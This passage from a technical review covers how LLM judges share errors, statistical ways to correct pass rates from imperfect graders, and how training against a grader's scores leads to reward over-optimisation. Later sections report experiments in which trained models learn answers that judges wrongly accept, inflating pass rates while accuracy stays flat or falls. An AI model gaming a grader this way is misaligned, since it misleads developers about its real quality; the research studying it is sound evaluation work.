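A language model supplies both probabilities. Suppose the second reviewer complains that an experiment lacks a control group. The model might assign this complaint a probability of 0.02 without seeing the first review, but 0.10 after reading the first reviewer's doubts about the experiment's design. The first review's score is then log(0.10/0.02), or about 1.6.

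Two reviews can resemble each other because they share a style or describe the same paper. GPT-4o therefore first rewrites both in a uniform style. A stricter version also shows the language model the paper's abstract in both cases, so that a review gets no credit for repeating it.

Xu and colleagues tested the score on about 180 student reviews that an instructor had graded A, B or C. Its rank correlation with the grades was 0.43, and the stricter version's was 0.48. GPT-4o reached 0.54 when it graded the reviews directly, but it was easier to fool. Padding reviews with meaningless sentences raised its scores. It also rated fictitious reviews, written by a model from the abstract alone, 0.7 standard deviations above real ones, while the stricter version rated them 0.6 standard deviations below.

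The method needs no ratings, but it needs reviews with independent human content. A reviewer who finds a flaw that nobody else noticed gets no credit for it, and two reviewers who share a misconception raise each other's scores. Xu and colleagues warn that if GPT-4o wrote all the reference reviews, GPT-4o could unfairly rank as the best reviewer.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Agreement among LLM judges is good evidence only if they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven developers. The judges read two sentences and decided whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The label was the majority verdict of 100 people. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of φ, their votes carry as much information as

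n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, n is 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The majority vote of a panel of nine model judges was 72.0% accurate, and the best single judge was 71.8% accurate. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Using models from different developers didn't make their errors independent, since the two judges in each of the three most similar pairs came from different companies. Dawid–Skene, a statistical method that estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes alone, did slightly worse than the majority vote.

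Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people disagree about, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. But on RewardBench, which has firmer labels, the nine judges were still worth only 1.99 votes, and the best member again beat the panel, by 95.5% to 92.7%. A developer without labels wouldn't know which member is best, so a panel can still be a sensible choice, though it deserves much less confidence than nine independent votes would.

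A common way to save human effort is to have people check only the outputs on which judges disagree, but this misses errors that all the judges share. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, changed a number or a name in true claims and gave the false versions to three small judges. If the judges erred independently, the rate at which all three accept a false claim would be the product of their individual rates. The actual rate was 3.1 times that product for altered numbers and 18.1 times for altered names. The errors were about equally correlated in both cases, so the ratio was probably larger for names because each judge accepted fewer of them, which made the expected rate tiny. When the same judges were given a trusted source text, they never all accepted a false claim.

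Graders of different designs can share mistakes too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three LLM judges with Jev, a grader that chooses among fixed answers and writes no reasoning. On seven sets of outputs with graded ratings, the LLM judges repeated 96.0% of Jev's most confident errors, when 50.3% would be expected if the errors were independent. The paper also tested a second grader of this kind, Perplexity's Decider, on HealthBench, a collection of chatbot replies to health questions. There, the LLM judges repeated 44.4% of Decider's most confident errors, compared with an expected 24.8%. Bad labels may explain part of this overlap, because when several people had rated an output that Jev confidently got wrong, they had usually disagreed about it. A jury combining the graders was never significantly more accurate than its most accurate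 member.

Choosing the jury separately for each output has a similar limit. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), each jury consisted of the judges predicted to be most reliable for that output, but the juries still failed where even the top-ranked judges struggled.

Feng and colleagues found that panels helped, but they measured consistency. On similar answers, a panel of three strong judges had an instability of 0.245, compared with 0.250 for its best member. Pooling votes cancels some random variation in the verdicts, even when shared errors remain.

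### Models that check a benchmark's labels

Shared errors also matter when developers use LLMs to check the labels of a new test. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) studied 348 pairs of English sentences in which one sentence is supposed to be more acceptable than the other. About 20 people had judged each pair, and for 19 pairs no majority supported the intended label. For example, people split evenly on "James is pleasant to flee from" and "James is apt to flee from".

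Three LLMs chose the better sentence in each pair. They agreed with the human majority on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did on average (93.4%). But they caught only 9% to 20% of the unsupported labels, while a single person caught 47%.

A checker that approved every label would agree with people on about 94.5% of pairs but catch none of the unsupported labels, so high agreement is weak evidence here. The gap between the LLMs and people in catching unsupported labels is uncertain because the set had only 19 of them. The gap was smaller on a French set with 112 unsupported labels, where the LLMs caught 38% to 46% and one person caught 50%.

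The LLMs also tended to object to good labels on pairs that other models found hard. Tang and Qu gave the English and French tests to ten other language models. Among pairs whose labels people supported, the models scored 18.9 points lower on those that Gemini 3.8 Flash had flagged than on those it had accepted. The models also scored lower on pairs that a single person had flagged, but the gap was smaller. Deleting everything Gemini flagged raised the models' scores by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number of random pairs left them unchanged. The ranking of the ten models hardly changed, but the filtered test overstated how close all of them were to mastering the grammar.

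## Statistical theory of imperfect graders

A developer who knows how often a grader makes mistakes can correct for them when estimating what share of a system's outputs are right, but can't use the correction to identify which ones. The main difficulty is knowing the error rates, because they vary from system to system and are hard to measure without labels.

### Correcting a pass rate

Let θ be the share of a system's outputs that are correct, and let TPR and FPR be the grader's true- and false-positive rates. The grader passes most of the correct outputs and some of the wrong ones, so

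pass rate = θ × TPR + (1 − θ) × FPR

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (pass rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose a grader accepts 95% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones. System B passes 80% of the time, so its true rate of correct answers is (0.80 − 0.50)/(0.95 − 0.50), or 0.667. System A passes 86% of the time, which gives a true rate of 0.80. Because the grader is lenient, the 6-point gap in pass rates understates A's true lead of 13.3 points by more than half.

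Now suppose A's wrong answers are more plausible than B's, and the grader accepts 70% of them. A's true rate is then (0.86 − 0.70)/(0.95 − 0.70), or 0.64, and B is the better system. The pass rates are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to tell which case is real.

Applying one pair of error rates to both systems can never reveal such a reversal. The corrected gap is

θ_A − θ_B = (pass rate of A − pass rate of B) / (TPR − FPR)

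and the denominator is positive for any grader better than chance. The correction therefore stretches the gap but keeps its direction.

### Two diagnostics and a reversed comparison

Fiedler (2026) studied this failure in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* and proposed two checks. The first is J = TPR − FPR, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts contain no information. The correction divides by J, so a one-point error in the pass rate becomes 2.2 points when J is 0.45 and 10 points when J is 0.1. The second is ΔJ, the difference in the grader's J between the two systems. In the example above, J is 0.45 for B and 0.25 for A.

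In the real case, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU-Pro. Two judges read each model's reasoning, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Fiedler used a third of the questions to measure the judges' error rates and the rest to compare the models. The table gives the biology results as Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

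| Estimate of the gap | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Both models corrected with Qwen's error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Each model corrected with its own error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |

Both judges put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction made the mistake about two to three times as large. The corrected 95% intervals excluded zero, so a developer would have been confident in the wrong answer. Using separate error rates removed most of the bias but made the intervals too wide to be very informative. With Mistral Large as the judge, the interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8.

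The diagnostics did give a warning, since Mistral Large's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. The main cause was the difference in true-positive rates, unlike in the invented example. Mistral accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but 75% of Gemma's, while its false-positive rates were similar, at 60% and 65%. Some of its rejections of correct answers may be reasonable, because the judges graded the reasoning, while the answer key covers only the final choice, which a model can get right for a bad reason.

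A small ΔJ doesn't guarantee a safe comparison. If a developer applies B's error rates to A, the error in A's estimate is, after rearranging Fiedler's formula,

[θ_A × ΔTPR + (1 − θ_A) × ΔFPR] / J_B

where ΔTPR and ΔFPR are the grader's rates on A minus its rates on B. If both rates rise by the same amount, ΔJ is zero but the error is not. This happened in a milder form on the mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, ΔJ was only −0.03, yet both of its rates were lower on Gemma 3's answers. The formula predicts an error of about −5 points. The shared correction gave a gap of −5.7 points when the true gap was +0.3, and its interval again excluded zero. Developers should therefore compare the two rates separately as well as checking ΔJ.

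Rankings can also reverse because the judge is weaker than the systems it grades. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove this for yes-or-no questions. Suppose a judge's answers serve as the key, and the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions. Model A gets the same 80 right plus 10 more, and model B gets the same 80 plus 15 more. Model A matches the judge on 90 questions, including the 10 that both get wrong, while model B matches it on only 85. Model B is better but scores lower, because correct answers that differ from the judge's count as errors.

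A judge can have high agreement with the truth and still rank systems in the wrong order. If it agrees with the correct verdict on a share r of a system's outputs, the pass rate it reports can be wrong by up to 1 − r in either direction. At 85% agreement, a judge could overstate one system's pass rate by 15 percentage points and understate another's by 15, so only a true gap of more than 30 points would guarantee the right order. This is a worst case, but leading models often differ by only a few points.

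### What verdicts reveal without labels

A single pass rate isn't enough to calculate θ, because the formula has three unknowns, but verdicts from several graders sometimes are. Dawid and Skene published a method for this in 1979, using doctors' assessments of patients as their example. It assumes that each output belongs to one of two hidden classes, correct or wrong, and that the graders' errors are independent within each class. A program can start by treating the majority verdict as the truth and estimating each grader's error rates from it. It then re-estimates whether each output is correct, giving more weight to the graders that seem reliable, and uses the results to update the error rates. It repeats these two steps until the estimates settle.

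Two graders are too few because there are five unknowns (θ and two error rates for each grader) and the verdicts supply only three independent facts. Two graders produce four patterns of verdicts (both pass, both fail, and two kinds of split), and the shares of these patterns add up to 1, so any three determine the fourth. Three graders produce eight patterns, which supply seven independent facts for seven unknowns.

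With three graders, the equations can in fact be solved. If errors are independent, the covariance between the verdicts of graders 1 and 2, which measures how far they pass the same outputs more often than chance, is

C₁₂ = θ(1 − θ) × J₁ × J₂

The other two pairs have similar equations, and combining all three isolates one grader:

θ(1 − θ) × J₁² = C₁₂ × C₁₃ / C₂₃

The share of outputs that all three graders pass then helps determine θ. Swapping the labels "correct" and "wrong" fits the verdicts equally well, so the developer has to assume that the graders are mostly better than chance to choose between the two labellings. The method also needs a mixture of correct and wrong outputs, and every grader has to be at least somewhat informative.

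The method fails when graders make the same errors. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct, and three graders all accept those 70 plus the same 20 fluent wrong ones, and reject the rest. Because the graders agree on every answer, the method estimates that 90% are correct and that all three graders are perfect, although their verdicts actually separate convincing answers from unconvincing ones.

With four graders, there are 15 facts for nine unknowns, so the extra six can be used to test the assumption that the graders' errors are independent. The test can detect two graders that share errors the others don't make, but not a mistake that all four make. The strongly correlated errors of Kohli's nine judges suggest that this is a problem in practice.

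Pairwise comparisons have a similar limit. Many judges prefer longer or more elaborate answers, and an obvious remedy is to estimate this preference and subtract it. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that the comparisons alone don't contain the information needed. They extend the Bradley–Terry model so that each answer has a quality q and a feature x, which is 1 if the answer is elaborate and 0 if it is plain. The judge's choice depends on the apparent quality

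q + c × x

where c is the strength of the bias. Suppose an elaborate answer has an apparent quality of 2.5. Its quality may be 1 with a bias of 1.5, or 2.5 with no bias. Both explanations predict exactly the same verdicts against every other answer. In 48 sets of real verdicts, Xu and colleagues found that no value of c fitted better than any other, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons didn't help. A bias towards the first answer shown is different, because a developer can show the same pair in both orders and measure the change.

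Correcting a score therefore requires an assumption, usually that elaborate answers are no better on average than plain ones. Xu and colleagues built a test where this is true. Each set had 30 answers made of true and false statements, and five of the answers were fully correct. Uncorrected verdicts from Llama 3.1 8B put half of the fully correct answers in the top five, and the correction raised this to 82%. It made no useful difference for the strongest judges, which showed little of the bias. The correction made results worse on SummEval, a collection of human-rated summaries, where the assumption seems to be false.

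Two kinds of extra information can replace the assumption. A developer can write the same content in a plain and an elaborate version, so that any preference between them must be bias. She can also label some answers and apply the correction only if it improves agreement with those labels. With at least ten labelled answers, this check never wrongly turned on the correction in 6,000 decisions, although the true error rate could be as high as 6%.

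### Bounds on the error rates

A developer may know a grader's error rates only roughly. Suppose system B's pass rate is 80%, the TPR is between 0.90 and 1, and the FPR is between 0.40 and 0.60. The correction then gives a true rate anywhere from 50% to 80%, a range too wide to help the developer choose between two good systems.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of human labels to bound each of the judge's error rates with a 75% interval. If people find 20 wrong answers and the judge accepted 10 of them, the interval for the FPR is about 38% to 62%. With 100 accepted out of 200, it narrows to about 46% to 54%. The method then searches for the θ, TPR and FPR that best explain the same human labels and a much larger set of judge verdicts, keeping TPR and FPR within their intervals.

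The restriction prevents implausible estimates of the error rates when labels are scarce, but it adds some bias because a 75% interval misses the true value about a quarter of the time. Shen and colleagues report that the mean squared error fell by up to 9% compared with other methods that treat all outputs alike. A version that estimates error rates separately according to the judge's confidence cut it by up to 30% compared with the strongest alternative. A 30% cut in mean squared error reduces the typical error by only about 16%. The gains were largest when there were few labels.

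### Combining a few labels with many scores

Prediction-powered inference avoids error rates altogether. People label a random sample of a system's outputs, and the grader scores both this sample and a much larger set. The estimate is

grader's average on the large set + average of (human label − grader's score) on the sample

For example, suppose a grader accepts 80% of 10,000 outputs. On a sample of 200, people accept 66% and the grader accepts 79%. The grader's rate is 13 points too high on the sample, so the estimate for all 10,000 is 80 − 13, or 67%. This estimate is right on average however biased the grader is, provided the sample is random and the human labels are correct. If people miss subtle errors, the estimate will include their mistakes.

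A refined version multiplies the grader's scores by a weight that depends on how well they track the human labels. If the scores are useless, the weight falls to zero and the estimate is the human average. Fiedler tested it on the biology questions, and it put the right model ahead with both judges. But it overstated the gap, which was really +4.8 points, estimating +14.9 with Mistral Large and +13.7 with Gemma 4 31B. The interval for Mistral Large excluded the true value. Both estimates used the same labelled questions, so one unlucky sample may explain both overestimates.

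The method needs new labels for every new system. A developer who reuses old labels is again assuming that the grader makes the same errors on both systems, and Fiedler shows that the estimate is then identical to the shared correction.

### The factor-of-two limit

How many labels a grader saves depends on ρ, the correlation between its verdicts and the correct ones. With unlimited free verdicts, the share of labels saved is ρ². For pass-or-fail verdicts,

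ρ² = θ(1 − θ) × J² / [pass rate × (1 − pass rate)]

For system B in the earlier example, this is 0.28, so 72 labels with the grader are as informative as 100 without it. For system A, whose mistakes are more plausible, the grader reduces the number of labels needed by only 12%. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better with the same random sample of pass-or-fail verdicts.

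Their main result applies when the judge agrees with the correct verdict no more often than the system gets the task right. In that case, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at best halve the number of labels needed, even if its verdicts cost nothing.

The most useful judge that meets this condition shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a system is wrong on a share e of its outputs. The judge must then make at least as many mistakes as the system does. It does the least damage by rejecting every wrong output and an equal number of correct ones, so that half of its rejections are right. In that case

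ρ² = (1 − 2e) / (2 − 2e)

which is below one half and approaches it as e shrinks. When the system is right 90% of the time, the saving is 44%. A judge with the same 90% agreement that misses half of the wrong outputs saves only 20%, and one that accepts everything saves nothing.

Dorner and colleagues calculated the possible savings on real data from MMLU, an older set of multiple-choice questions, and MT-Bench. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the saving exceeded half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead increased the saving, but not above half for the strongest models. The judges date from 2024 or earlier, but the proof doesn't depend on their age, and stronger judges are usually used to evaluate stronger systems.

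The limit disappears when judging is much easier than the task. If the judge makes a fraction ε of the system's mistakes, it can reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of up to 2/ε, so a judge that makes a quarter of the mistakes could in principle reduce it by a factor of eight. Judging may be this much easier when the judge has a correct reference answer or grades a weak system. It usually isn't when the judge is looking for subtle errors in the work of a model as capable as itself.

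### Measured savings in translation

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* estimates how much human annotation a grader saves on six sets of human-scored translations from WMT. Because the aim is to estimate the difference in quality between two systems, the researchers subtracted one system's human score from the other's for each passage, did the same with the grader's scores, and correlated the two sets of differences. The square of this correlation, averaged over all pairs of systems, is the estimated share of annotation saved. The table compares the best grader on each set with BLEU.

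| Translations | Best grader | Annotation saved, % | Saved by BLEU, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | MetricX | 15.5 | 1.3 |
| English–Russian, 2022 | MetricX | 13.5 | 1.4 |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | COMET-22 | 9.3 | 0.5 |
| English–Chinese, 2023 | CometKiwi | 18.6 | 0.3 |
| Japanese–English, 2023 | CometKiwi-XXL | 10.1 | 1.6 |
| Czech–Ukrainian, 2024 | MetricX-24 | 12.4 | 4.3 |

The best graders saved less than a fifth of the annotation, far below the 50% limit. GEMBA, which prompts an LLM to grade, saved 6% to 9% on the three sets that include it. Graders from 2026 may do better.

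These small savings came from graders that rank whole systems very well. On the English–Chinese set, CometKiwi's average scores for the systems correlated at 0.99 with the human averages. For the difference between two translations of the same passage, its correlation with human scores was only about 0.43, roughly the square root of 0.186. On all six sets, graders also tracked the scores of individual translations better than the differences between two translations. A grader can track individual scores partly by recognising which passages are hard to translate, but that doesn't help it decide which of two translations of the same passage is better.

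Intervals calculated only from the scores of the grader, GEMBA, were very narrow and contained the true difference about 30% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. Adding human labels raised this to close to 95%, and the intervals were narrower than those calculated from the labels alone.

The standard significance test for the combined method can produce too many false positives when samples are very small. In simulations with 20 labels, it found a difference between equally good systems up to 12% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. A permutation test, which randomly reverses the signs of the score differences to see how large a gap chance can produce, stayed close to 5%.

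## What happens when models are trained or selected with a grader

A fixed benchmark measures a grader's accuracy on outputs that the grader did not help choose. Training or best-of-N selection with the grader's scores searches for outputs that the grader rates highly, including those it overrates.

Suppose a grader is accurate except that it gives top marks to one kind of bad answer, which a model writes once in every 1,000 attempts. On a benchmark made from that model's answers, this fault would lower the grader's accuracy by about a tenth of a percentage point. If the grader were used to pick the best of several answers, the bad answer would win about 0.4% of the time with 4 candidates and 63% of the time with 1,000, since 1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63. Training can do even more damage, because each high reward for the bad answer makes the model more likely to write it again.

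### Reward over-optimisation

Reward over-optimisation occurs when pushing a grader's score higher makes the outputs worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models, by reinforcement learning or by best-of-N selection with N as high as 60,000, and scored the results with the gold model.

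Both scores rose at first. The small model's score then kept rising while the gold score levelled off and fell. To compare amounts of optimisation, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of outputs has moved from that of the starting model. For best-of-N selection it is

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

which is 0.64 for best-of-4 and 5.9 for best-of-1,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score from best-of-N selection closely follows

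gain = d × (a − b × d)

Here a measures how fast quality rises at first, and b measures how strongly the small model's errors lower it. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more training comparisons generally gave higher gold scores.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated this kind of experiment with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, and worked out how the amount of preference data limits the gain. If K is the KL divergence that training may use and M the number of comparisons, the gain in true quality is at most about

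σ × √(2 × min{K, log(pM)})

where σ is the spread in quality among outputs and p is the share of all possible outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit exists because comparisons reveal nothing about outputs they don't cover, and the best of m draws from a normal distribution is only about σ√(2 log m) above the average. Once K exceeds log(pM), more optimisation can't raise the limit. More data raises it very slowly. If p is 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 adds about 12%. A law of this form fitted Aouad and colleagues' measurements well, with reward models of up to 4 billion parameters.

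### Why errors about the best outputs matter most

Neither formula shows which of a grader's errors do the damage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, prove a theorem about this. It starts from the usual training objective, which is the average score minus a penalty β for each unit of KL divergence. The best solution multiplies the probability of every output by

e^(score/β)

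and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1. With a penalty of 0.2, an output that scores 1.0 gains on one that scores 0.9 by a factor of e^0.5, or 1.6. With a penalty of 0.02 the factor is e^5, or 148. A small penalty therefore concentrates the model on outputs at the very top of the grader's scale, and the order of the others hardly matters.

To calculate the effect, measure an output's true quality by its percentile among the starting model's outputs. This is also its chance of beating a random one of them. Let q(u) be the true quality of outputs that the grader scores at u. The trained model's win rate against the starting model is then

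win rate = ∫₀¹ q(u) × e^(u/β) du / [β × (e^(1/β) − 1)]

This is an average of true quality, with weights that grow exponentially with the score. For an accurate grader, q(u) = u. If the grader ranks the top tenth in reverse, q(u) = 1.9 − u for scores above 0.9, so the output it scores highest is at the 90th percentile of true quality and the best output scores 0.9.

The table applies the formula to an accurate grader and three faulty ones. The second column gives the best-of-N selection with about the same KL divergence.

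| Penalty | Similar to best of | Accurate grader | Top tenth reversed | Bottom tenth reversed | Bottom nine-tenths reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.807 | 0.803 | 0.807 | 0.493 |
| 0.04 | 24 | 0.960 | 0.925 | 0.960 | 0.893 |
| 0.02 | 49 | 0.980 | 0.919 | 0.980 | 0.974 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.990 | 0.910 | 0.990 | 0.990 |

Reversing the top tenth barely changes the win rate at a penalty of 0.2, but lowers it by six points at 0.02. As the penalty shrinks, the win rate rises to a peak at about 0.04, then falls towards 0.9 because the model settles on the outputs the grader scores highest. Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall. Reversing the bottom tenth has almost no effect at any penalty.

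Zhang and colleagues conclude that a grader can guide training well if it ranks the best outputs correctly. The last column shows that this holds only when optimisation is strong. A grader that ranks only the top tenth of outputs correctly gives nearly perfect results at a penalty of 0.01, but at 0.2, where optimisation is weaker, it produces a model slightly worse than the one the developer started with.

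The theorem assumes that true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, which does little harm when quality is a percentile. It also assumes that the score depends only on true quality, so two equally good outputs always get the same score. Real graders violate this assumption whenever they score an answer higher for being longer or more polished. In the example, the grader's worst mistake at the top is to promote an output from the 90th percentile, so the win rate can't drop below 0.9 under strong optimisation. A real grader may give its highest score to a poor output, and the win rate could then fall much further.

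### An experiment with good and great answers

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by training Qwen3-8B-Base with rubrics. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, then compared two answers and added criteria that distinguished them. The answers came either from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which the researchers call "good", or from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they call "great". Some rubrics went through several rounds of comparison, and the last version used answers from a wider set of strong models. During training, GPT-4.1 mini checked each criterion.

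The table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answer to one from Qwen3-8B, a finished model of the same size. The last column shows how often the rubrics ranked two Qwen3-8B answers in the same order as GPT-4.1 did. All figures are percentages.

| Rubrics | General prompts | Health | Finance | Agreement on strong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 31.3 | 21.7 | 37.2 | 40.3 |
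| Refined on one good pair | 33.5 | 22.4 | 39.1 | 42.2 |
| Refined on one great pair | 36.8 | 26.5 | 42.2 | 45.8 |
| Refined on four great pairs | 38.7 | 31.4 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Refined on four great and varied pairs | 39.7 | 34.4 | 49.6 | 47.9 |

The cleanest comparison is between one good pair and one great pair, because only the quality of the answers differs. Using the great pair instead of the good one raised the win rate by three or four points in each domain. The four-pair rubrics did better still, but they were also based on more answers. In longer runs, models trained on the simpler rubrics peaked early and then quickly got worse, while those trained on the four-pair rubrics declined later.

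The researchers counted ties as wrong, so agreement below 50% doesn't mean that the rubrics were worse than chance, but it does suggest that they often couldn't separate two strong answers. On weaker answers, from the untrained base model, agreement was between 66% and 70%. The explanation also doesn't fit every result, because the varied pairs gave the best models after training but slightly lower agreement on strong answers than the four ordinary great pairs.

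GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so part of the gain may come from producing the kind of answer GPT-4.1 tends to score highly. Two benchmarks with rubrics written by experts provide an outside check. On HealthBench, the score was 0.300 with the original rubrics, 0.291 after one good pair, 0.316 after one great pair and 0.351 with the varied pairs. The finance scores rose from 0.269 to 0.302. The benefit of great answers therefore seems to go beyond closer agreement with GPT-4.1, though language models also apply the experts' rubrics on these benchmarks.

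### Self-play on school mathematics

Where an answer key exists, a researcher can check a grader's scores against it throughout training. Zhou did this with self-play, in which a model learns from its own judgements of its answers. In each of two rounds, Qwen3-4B answered 128 school mathematics questions four times each and judged its answers without a reference answer. Training then made accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely.

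On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy went from 21% before training to 20% after. The judge accepted 65% of wrong answers before training and 91% after. In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded answers that matched the answer key and kept everything else the same. Accuracy then rose by about three points and the judge's overestimate did not change, so the judge's rewards caused the inflation.

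Judges that had played no part in the training also accepted the new errors. Zhou formed a jury from Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, and counted an answer as accepted only if all three accepted it. In the run with the smallest effect, the jury accepted 44% of the wrong answers before self-play and 55% afterwards. The average after self-play was 65% over three runs. Rewarding the model for satisfying the whole jury made this worse, raising the share of wrong answers that the jury accepted from 41% to 73%. As in Kohli's panel of nine, judges from different developers shared errors.

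How large can the gap between a judge's pass rate and the truth become? If A is the model's accuracy, the pass rate is A × TPR + (1 − A) × FPR, as before. Subtracting A gives

gap = (1 − A) × FPR − A × (1 − TPR)

FPR is at most 1, and the second term can only reduce the gap, so

gap ≤ 1 − A

At an accuracy of 0.20 the limit is 0.80, and Zhou measured a gap of 0.74. If A is the current accuracy, no experiment could exceed the limit, because it is just another way of saying that a pass rate can't exceed 1, though Zhou calls it falsifiable. The limit gives the largest possible gap but doesn't predict whether training will produce one.

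Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by having the model answer without its normal reasoning. When the model used reasoning on a related set of problems, accuracy started at 0.84 and the gap after self-play was only 0.086. The judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers in that run, so the gap was small mainly because there were few wrong answers to accept. A model working near the limit of its ability makes more mistakes, so the gap can be larger.

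The models were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and the effect didn't appear every time. When Gemma-3-12B trained on its own verdicts, the pass rate rose without any gain in accuracy in three of five runs, and it didn't change significantly in the other two. When Zhou used a judge that had to commit to its own answer before grading as the reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, though accuracy didn't rise.

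### Weaker and stronger judges

A more accurate judge should make fewer errors that a model can learn to exploit during training. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) measured how much this helps by training two small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics in 12 pairings with different judges. No judge saw the reference answers. At the start, Wang set each judge's cut-off so that it accepted 80% of correct answers.

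The table shows results for the smaller model, which has half a billion parameters and started at 33% accuracy. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 43 | 99 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45 | 99 | 9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45 | 91 | 11 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 27 | 89 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27 | 86 | 25 |
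| Llama 3.1 8B | 28 | 76 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16 | 47 | 33 |

Every judge accepted far more wrong answers after training than before. Training with the weakest judges nearly destroyed the model's ability to solve the problems, while training with the strongest left it unchanged. Qwen2.5 7B accepted one wrong answer, from the larger of the two trained models, that a reader might also accept. It was correct until its last line, where the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

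Before training began, Wang used a fixed test to measure how reliably each judge scored correct answers above wrong ones. Judges that did better on this test tended to have smaller increases in their acceptance of wrong answers after training. The rank correlation was −0.69, but this estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Size did not predict the results well across model families. Three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended up accepting 47%, 76% and 89% of wrong answers.

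The training recipe itself may have been too weak to improve the smaller model, since its accuracy rose by only two points, within the margin of error, even when Wang used the answer key to reward it. The larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained 5.4 points from the answer key, but no judge raised its average accuracy by more than 3.7 points at any stage.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied bigger models and open-ended questions. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and science prompts, each with its own rubric, using a weak grader (GPT-4o mini) and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). On a fixed sample of medical answers, the weak grader agreed with a panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 83% of the criteria, and the strong grader agreed with it on 92%. The panel also checked the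 answers during training.

Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the grader had just begun to count as met and calculated the percentage that all three panel members rejected. The table shows these percentages.

| Grader used in training | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Rose from 39 to 65 | Rose from 63 to 75 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15 and 21 | Stayed between 19 and 28 |

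A nine-point difference on a fixed test became a difference of more than 40 points by the end of medical training. The first figures are already high because they cover only newly credited criteria, where a grader makes mistakes more often than on criteria in general. Repeating the weak-grader medical experiment with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters gave a similar rise of about 25 points.

Training with the weak grader eventually reduced the model's real quality, as measured by HealthBench. Its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong grader, the score was still rising at the end of training.

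Even training with the strong grader didn't make the answers better overall. The panel preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of prompts when it used the medical rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness and 2.9 for conciseness. A grader can therefore apply its criteria accurately and still reward worse answers if the criteria leave out something important. No people rated these answers, and the researchers trained each configuration only once.

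### When fixed tests and the gold judge mislead

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that looked almost equally good on a fixed test. GPT-OSS-120B, the gold judge, scored about 164,000 outputs from 0 to 9. The researchers trained Qwen3 models to reproduce these scores, some directly and some after writing out their reasoning, then used these judges to train three language models.

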